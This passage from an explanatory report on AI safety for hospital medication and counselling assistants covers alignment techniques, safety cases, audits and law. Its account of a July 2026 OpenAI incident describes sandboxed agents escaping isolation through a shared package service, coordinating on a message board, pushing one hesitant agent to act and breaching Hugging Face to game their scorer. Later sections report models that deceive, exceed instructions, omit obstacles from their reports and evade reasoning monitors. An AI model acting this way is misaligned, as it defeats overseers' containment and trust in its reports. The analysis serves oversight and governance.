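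Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, quote that conclusion and accept the case for several layers, but object that the layers may share failure modes, meaning conditions in which a technique has a real chance of failing. They checked seven techniques against seven such conditions. The table shows their judgements for four techniques and six conditions. It omits the seventh condition, which concerns whether developers would be willing to pay for the technique.

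| Condition | RLHF | AI feedback | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Not vulnerable |
| The model pretends to share its developers' aims | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Not vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| AI systems collude | Not vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Not vulnerable |
| Narrow fine-tuning causes broad misbehaviour | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Not vulnerable |
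| Judging a task is no easier than doing it | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Not vulnerable |
| Safety training generalises in dangerous ways | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |

In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering finds patterns in a model's activations that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and strengthens or weakens those patterns.

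Every condition that threatens RLHF in this table also threatens AI feedback, so combining them adds less protection than it might seem. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, because only the last condition threatens both. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one with common weaknesses.

The table records yes-or-no judgements, mostly based on theory, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. Two techniques can be vulnerable to the same condition and still fail on different occasions, so the overlap can't be used to estimate c in the formula. The analysis deals mainly with training and design, and leaves out monitoring and safety evaluations. Dung and Mai say these measures are promising additions because they differ from the techniques analysed.

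Their objection is therefore strongest against relying on several kinds of training, and weaker against adding permissions or a fixed dose rule, which do not depend on how a model generalises. But safeguards outside the model can also share a weakness, as an incident at OpenAI showed in July 2026.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran them as agents in sandboxes, without its usual safeguards, to measure their full abilities. The agents were supposed to have no internet access and, in most cases, no contact with one another. But their sandboxes all used the same internal service to download software packages, and that service could reach the internet.

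OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the problem to May, when an agent in a training run left a note on the shared service asking others for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and began using the service as a message board. By 26 May, some had also used it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both the messaging and the internet access around that time.

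In late June, agents gained administrator access to the service. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and responders traced the activity to an evaluation, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The service failed on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, closed the weaknesses it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July. The leaders handling the response did not know how significant the message board was.

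The next day, agents found another way to the internet through the rebuilt service and set up a new message board. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI received another alert on 19 July, linked the attack to its agents the next day and announced this on 21 July.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They were looking for a way to fool the program that scored their work, and attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how that program worked. They believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers,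 but OpenAI's version did not.

Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI describes one that hesitated to run unauthorised code until another agent told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. Agents that can influence one another are poor checks on each other's behaviour.

The ban on internet access and the separation between agents were not independent safeguards, because both depended on the shared service. Training had also made the behaviour more likely. OpenAI's review found that agents had sometimes earned rewards in training by probing systems outside their task, and that this became more common during one of the training runs used to produce the main model.

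METR's outside investigation supports part of this account. Its team received about 1,300 transcripts and took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models. It did not examine the events in May or check OpenAI's own report. It relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts, and it called those agents often unreliable.

The agents in this incident had instructions to exploit software, a very large amount of computing time and fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products, so the incident doesn't show how often an ordinary assistant would escape its limits. In preliminary tests afterwards, OpenAI found that the instructions and surrounding software used in its products could make attacks on infrastructure outside the task more than a hundred times rarer. A hospital should still ask its supplier which services its assistant shares with other systems and what those services can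 reach.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI removed the package service from the research environment where the agents had run. It now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls, so one failure should not open a route to the internet. It is also developing tools that use its own models to check regularly for weaknesses.

OpenAI is also expanding its use of software that reads agents' written reasoning and actions for signs of cheating or attempts to get around safeguards. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI is also building a system to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds. In June, the run continued because staff saw no need to stop it.

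OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the company improved the monitoring after studying this incident, so the claim is weaker evidence of how the monitoring would handle a different one. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

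A hospital could adopt the same default by leaving an order unsigned until a pharmacist has resolved any doubt about it. Unlike pausing an evaluation, however, delaying an antibiotic can harm a patient, so the hospital would also need a way to prescribe without the assistant and enough staff to use it at night.

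## Safety cases, audits and legal duties

After training a model and adding safeguards, a developer still has to convince others that the system is safe enough to use. Test results alone are not sufficient, because someone has to explain why good results mean that patients will be safe. A safety case, an idea from safety-critical industries, provides that explanation. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

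*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents safety cases as one way for developers of the most advanced models to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or release. It does not cover companies that build products on another company's model, as many hospital suppliers do, so a hospital would need a separate case for its own assistant.

### A safety case for one claim

Suppose a hospital asks its supplier to show that the medication assistant will not recommend a fatal dose. Tests cannot prove this, however many are run, so the supplier must first make a claim that evidence can support. It might claim that the assistant shows staff a fatal dose in fewer than one order in a million, and argue as follows.

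| Step | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model | It drafts a fatal dose in fewer than 1 order in 10,000 | 30,000 independent test orders, none with a fatal dose |
| Dose rule | It lets through fewer than 1 in 100 of those doses | 300 planted fatal doses, all blocked |
| Whole system | Staff see a fatal dose in fewer than 1 order in a million | 1/10,000 × 1/100 |

Each set of tests gives 95% confidence in its own step, so the supplier can be at least 90% confident that both steps hold.

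The multiplication is the weakest part of the argument because a wrong weight in the record can make both steps fail, as in the earlier example of the child. If one order in 10,000 relies on a weight so wrong that the normal calculation gives a fatal dose, staff see a fatal dose at least 100 times as often as the supplier claims. Testers would miss this in both sets of tests if they also took the weight from the record.

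If staff reweighed each patient and caught 99% of the wrong weights, the rest would add one fatal dose per million orders to the one the safety case already allows. The supplier would then have to claim two per million or improve another safeguard.

The supplier would also have to recheck the safety case after any change to the model, its system prompt or the drug list. Even so, writing the argument down is useful because a pharmacist who can't judge a language model can still ask where the patient's weight came from.

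### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during an evaluation, so a safety case written just before release would have come too late. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

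A safety case would cover how training shapes the model's behaviour, how developers contain the model, and how they monitor it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the main measures. Developers should check training tasks for flaws that let a model earn rewards by cheating, and penalise attempts to cheat. They should track how often the model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels of this recognition that block further progress. They should also use checkpoints from the training run to attack their own sandboxes, and keep records of agents' activity that nobody can alter.

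Another rule is that automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning. Suppose a coding model writes that it will fake a test result, and then does so. A grader that reads the reasoning would give it a low score. Training could then teach the model to stop faking results, or to fake them without writing down the plan, in which case the staff who monitor its reasoning would lose their warning. A grader that sees only the result can still penalise any faking it detects, without directly rewarding the model for hiding its plan.

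OpenAI had not always kept to this rule. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, graders saw the reasoning during some of the training of recent OpenAI models. OpenAI concluded that this had not harmed its ability to monitor the models, and Redwood Research mostly agreed with the analysis. The rule removes one source of pressure on a model to hide its reasoning, but hidden reasoning could still arise in other ways.

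*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the most detailed account of how OpenAI would review a safety case. A colleague looks for flaws in the case and independently estimates the risk in a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run. An unanswered priority alert pauses the run automatically. After a serious incident, OpenAI would publish its findings.

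In the hospital example, a good dissent report would have included a question about the weight. But everyone with a veto works for the company that wants the run to continue. OpenAI says it is putting the guidelines into practice and would give auditors enough access to check the safety cases. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the release of a finished model.

### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

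OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most capable model, in October 2026. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had shown high levels of deception. It also went beyond its instructions without checking back for directions.

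These faults are especially serious in an agent, because a person who reads only the agent's report may not find out what it did. OpenAI promised after the GPT-4o episode to let such faults block a release, and it kept that promise by holding the model back.

In a separate incident on 20 September, a model in training got limited internet access through a flaw in a network setting, and OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a control that can, within 35 seconds of a command, stop research models from producing further output. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, OpenAI said that it now trains frontier models without live internet access and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to release.

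OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) adds that OpenAI had found GPT-6.1 lacking in how it told users about the work it had done. The successor may share some of this weakness. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator thezvi quotes the new model's system card, the safety report that OpenAI publishes with a release. According to the card, GPT-6.2 performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra in most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. The comparison is with GPT-6, so outsiders can't tell from it how much OpenAI improved on the shelved GPT-6.1.

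GPT-6.2 also showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 did, and it was better at evading reasoning monitors in some tests. Both findings weaken a safety case, because its evidence comes largely from tests and monitoring. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing them. They also show that holding back one model doesn't mean the next is free of the same problems.

### What developers disclose about RLHF

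Casper and colleagues listed what companies should disclose if they use RLHF to train models for high-stakes work. The table compares their main requests with OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Requested disclosure | GPT-6 Astra system card |
|---|---|
| How the company chose and trained its labellers, what feedback they gave and how consistent they were | About one page on all data and training |
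| How the reward model was trained, how it treats disagreement, and how it did in tests | No heading on reward models in the chapters on training, safety, alignment or monitoring |
| Tests of the finished policy, including attacks and dangerous abilities | Long chapters that cover jailbreaks, health, deception and agents |
| Internal and external audits | Sections on evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research |
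| Expected failures and plans for monitoring them | Forecasts of misbehaviour, and almost 30 pages on how well monitoring works |

The card gives far more space to the model's behaviour than to the human feedback used to train it. A single page has little room for details about labellers, but Ouyang and colleagues' 2022 paper on InstructGPT reported the number of contractors, how often they agreed and the instructions they followed.

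Hospitals need to know how the finished model behaves. Details about its labellers predict this only indirectly, particularly now that training combines many kinds of reward, but they help testers decide what to check. If no clinicians labelled the medical answers, the hospital should suspect that training rewarded confident mistakes, and should have clinicians test for them. Casper and colleagues suggested that companies give auditors private access to any details that would be risky to publish.

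### Who audits the developers

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic later gave staff of the research organisation METR what it called "employee-like access" to its systems, but advised its employees not to share some information, such as model architectures (The Wall Street Journal, *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*).

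OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

- Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
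- Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions, which is a useful protection because readers will at least know that something is missing.

The evaluators still have less than the employee-like access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged. They can't read internal Slack messages, face limits on whom they can talk to, and won't check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Outsiders therefore won't learn from these audits whether a senior leader ever used the veto.

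Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve full reports. The companies have trade secrets to protect, but they also choose their evaluators, so without a common standard, an evaluator who insists on publishing more can lose the work to one who accepts tighter limits.

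### Guaranteed Safe AI

Audits and tests can only sample what a system does. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes replacing some of this evidence with mathematical guarantees. The approach has three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, a specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that world model. The guarantee can also be a limit on the probability of harm.

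A simplified world model for one drug might be

peak level in the blood = dose / (V × weight)

where V varies between patients from 0.8 to 1.2 litres per kilogram. Suppose the specification requires the peak to stay below 25 milligrams per litre. The verifier has to check the worst case, where V is 0.8. For a child of 20 kilograms, a 300-milligram dose gives a peak of at most 18.75, so the verifier can prove that it meets the specification.

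For the child wrongly recorded at 44 kilograms, the assistant drafted an order for 660 milligrams. At the recorded weight, the worst-case peak is again 18.75, and the proof succeeds. The proof contains no mistake, but its world model uses the wrong weight. At the child's real weight of 20 kilograms, the peak could reach 41.25.

The central objection to this approach is that a proof applies to the real world only if the world model is accurate enough, and nobody can prove that it is. The problem is worse for human behavior than for pharmacology, because good equations exist for many drugs but not for how a suicidal person will respond to a particular sentence.

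Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the guarantee is relative to the world model. They reply that the model doesn't have to be complete if it allows for its own uncertainty, and that people can inspect and test a written model far more easily than the weights of a neural network. For example, the hospital could have the model allow for any weight from 16 to 44 kilograms for a six-year-old. The worst-case peak for 660 milligrams would then be about 52, so the verifier would reject the order but still accept a 300-milligram dose.

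The drawback is that a six-year-old who really weighs 44 kilograms could no longer get an automatic order for 320 milligrams or more, even though 320 milligrams is less than half of the usual dose. A person would have to confirm the weight first, which seems worthwhile for a dangerous drug. The reply is much weaker for counselling, because a model that allowed for every possible reaction would probably reject every answer.

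### What the law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act sets the most direct rules on accuracy. It requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers must state the system's accuracy in the instructions, and the system must cope with errors and attempts to manipulate it. The Act doesn't set a maximum failure rate, so what counts as "appropriate" will depend on technical standards and regulators. The Act also requires providers to help human overseers stay aware of automation bias.

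These duties don't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as triage of emergency patients, and the later one is for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Those products included medical devices when the EU passed the Act.

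Medical-device law already applies. In the EU, software that informs treatment decisions usually needs approval from an independent body, and falls into the strictest class if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. In the United States, some software that advises clinicians is exempt from regulation as a device. One condition is that clinicians can review the basis for each recommendation themselves and don't have to rely mainly on the software. The CORA study showed that doctors can review the sources and still accept a wrong answer, so a hospital shouldn't treat this exemption as evidence that human review will work.

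Developers of the largest models have separate duties. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how it meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The framework covers models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally. California's law requires large developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident, so a wrong dose that kills one child falls far below the threshold.

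Illinois also has an audit law, but its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act (2025) bears more directly on counselling. The act bars companies from offering therapy through AI and forbids therapists to let AI make treatment decisions. Licensed professionals may still use it for administrative work. A violation can carry a penalty of up to $10,000. The act avoids the need to prove that a counselling model is safe, but people in Illinois also lose any benefit a good one might bring.

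### What developers have only promised

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed it, and it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*). OpenAI presents its agreements with the four evaluators as a way to meet its commitments under the accord, so the accord may have had some effect.

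The companies' own safety policies are voluntary too, although California's law requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a system with "High" capability in an area such as biology needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. Anthropic's policy calls for an overall risk report every three to six months. As thezvi points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company can change that policy at any time.

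Signing the EU's code of practice is voluntary, but the duties behind it are binding, and signing is one way for developers to show that they comply. Signatories agree to justify in writing why a model's most serious risks are acceptable, which is close to making a safety case.

By 1 December 2026, OpenAI had proposed a shared standard that would require every company to prove its safeguards were adequate before its models passed a set level of capability. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the standard and what role governments would play. Capability would be measured partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published for its own models because they come from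 internal code.
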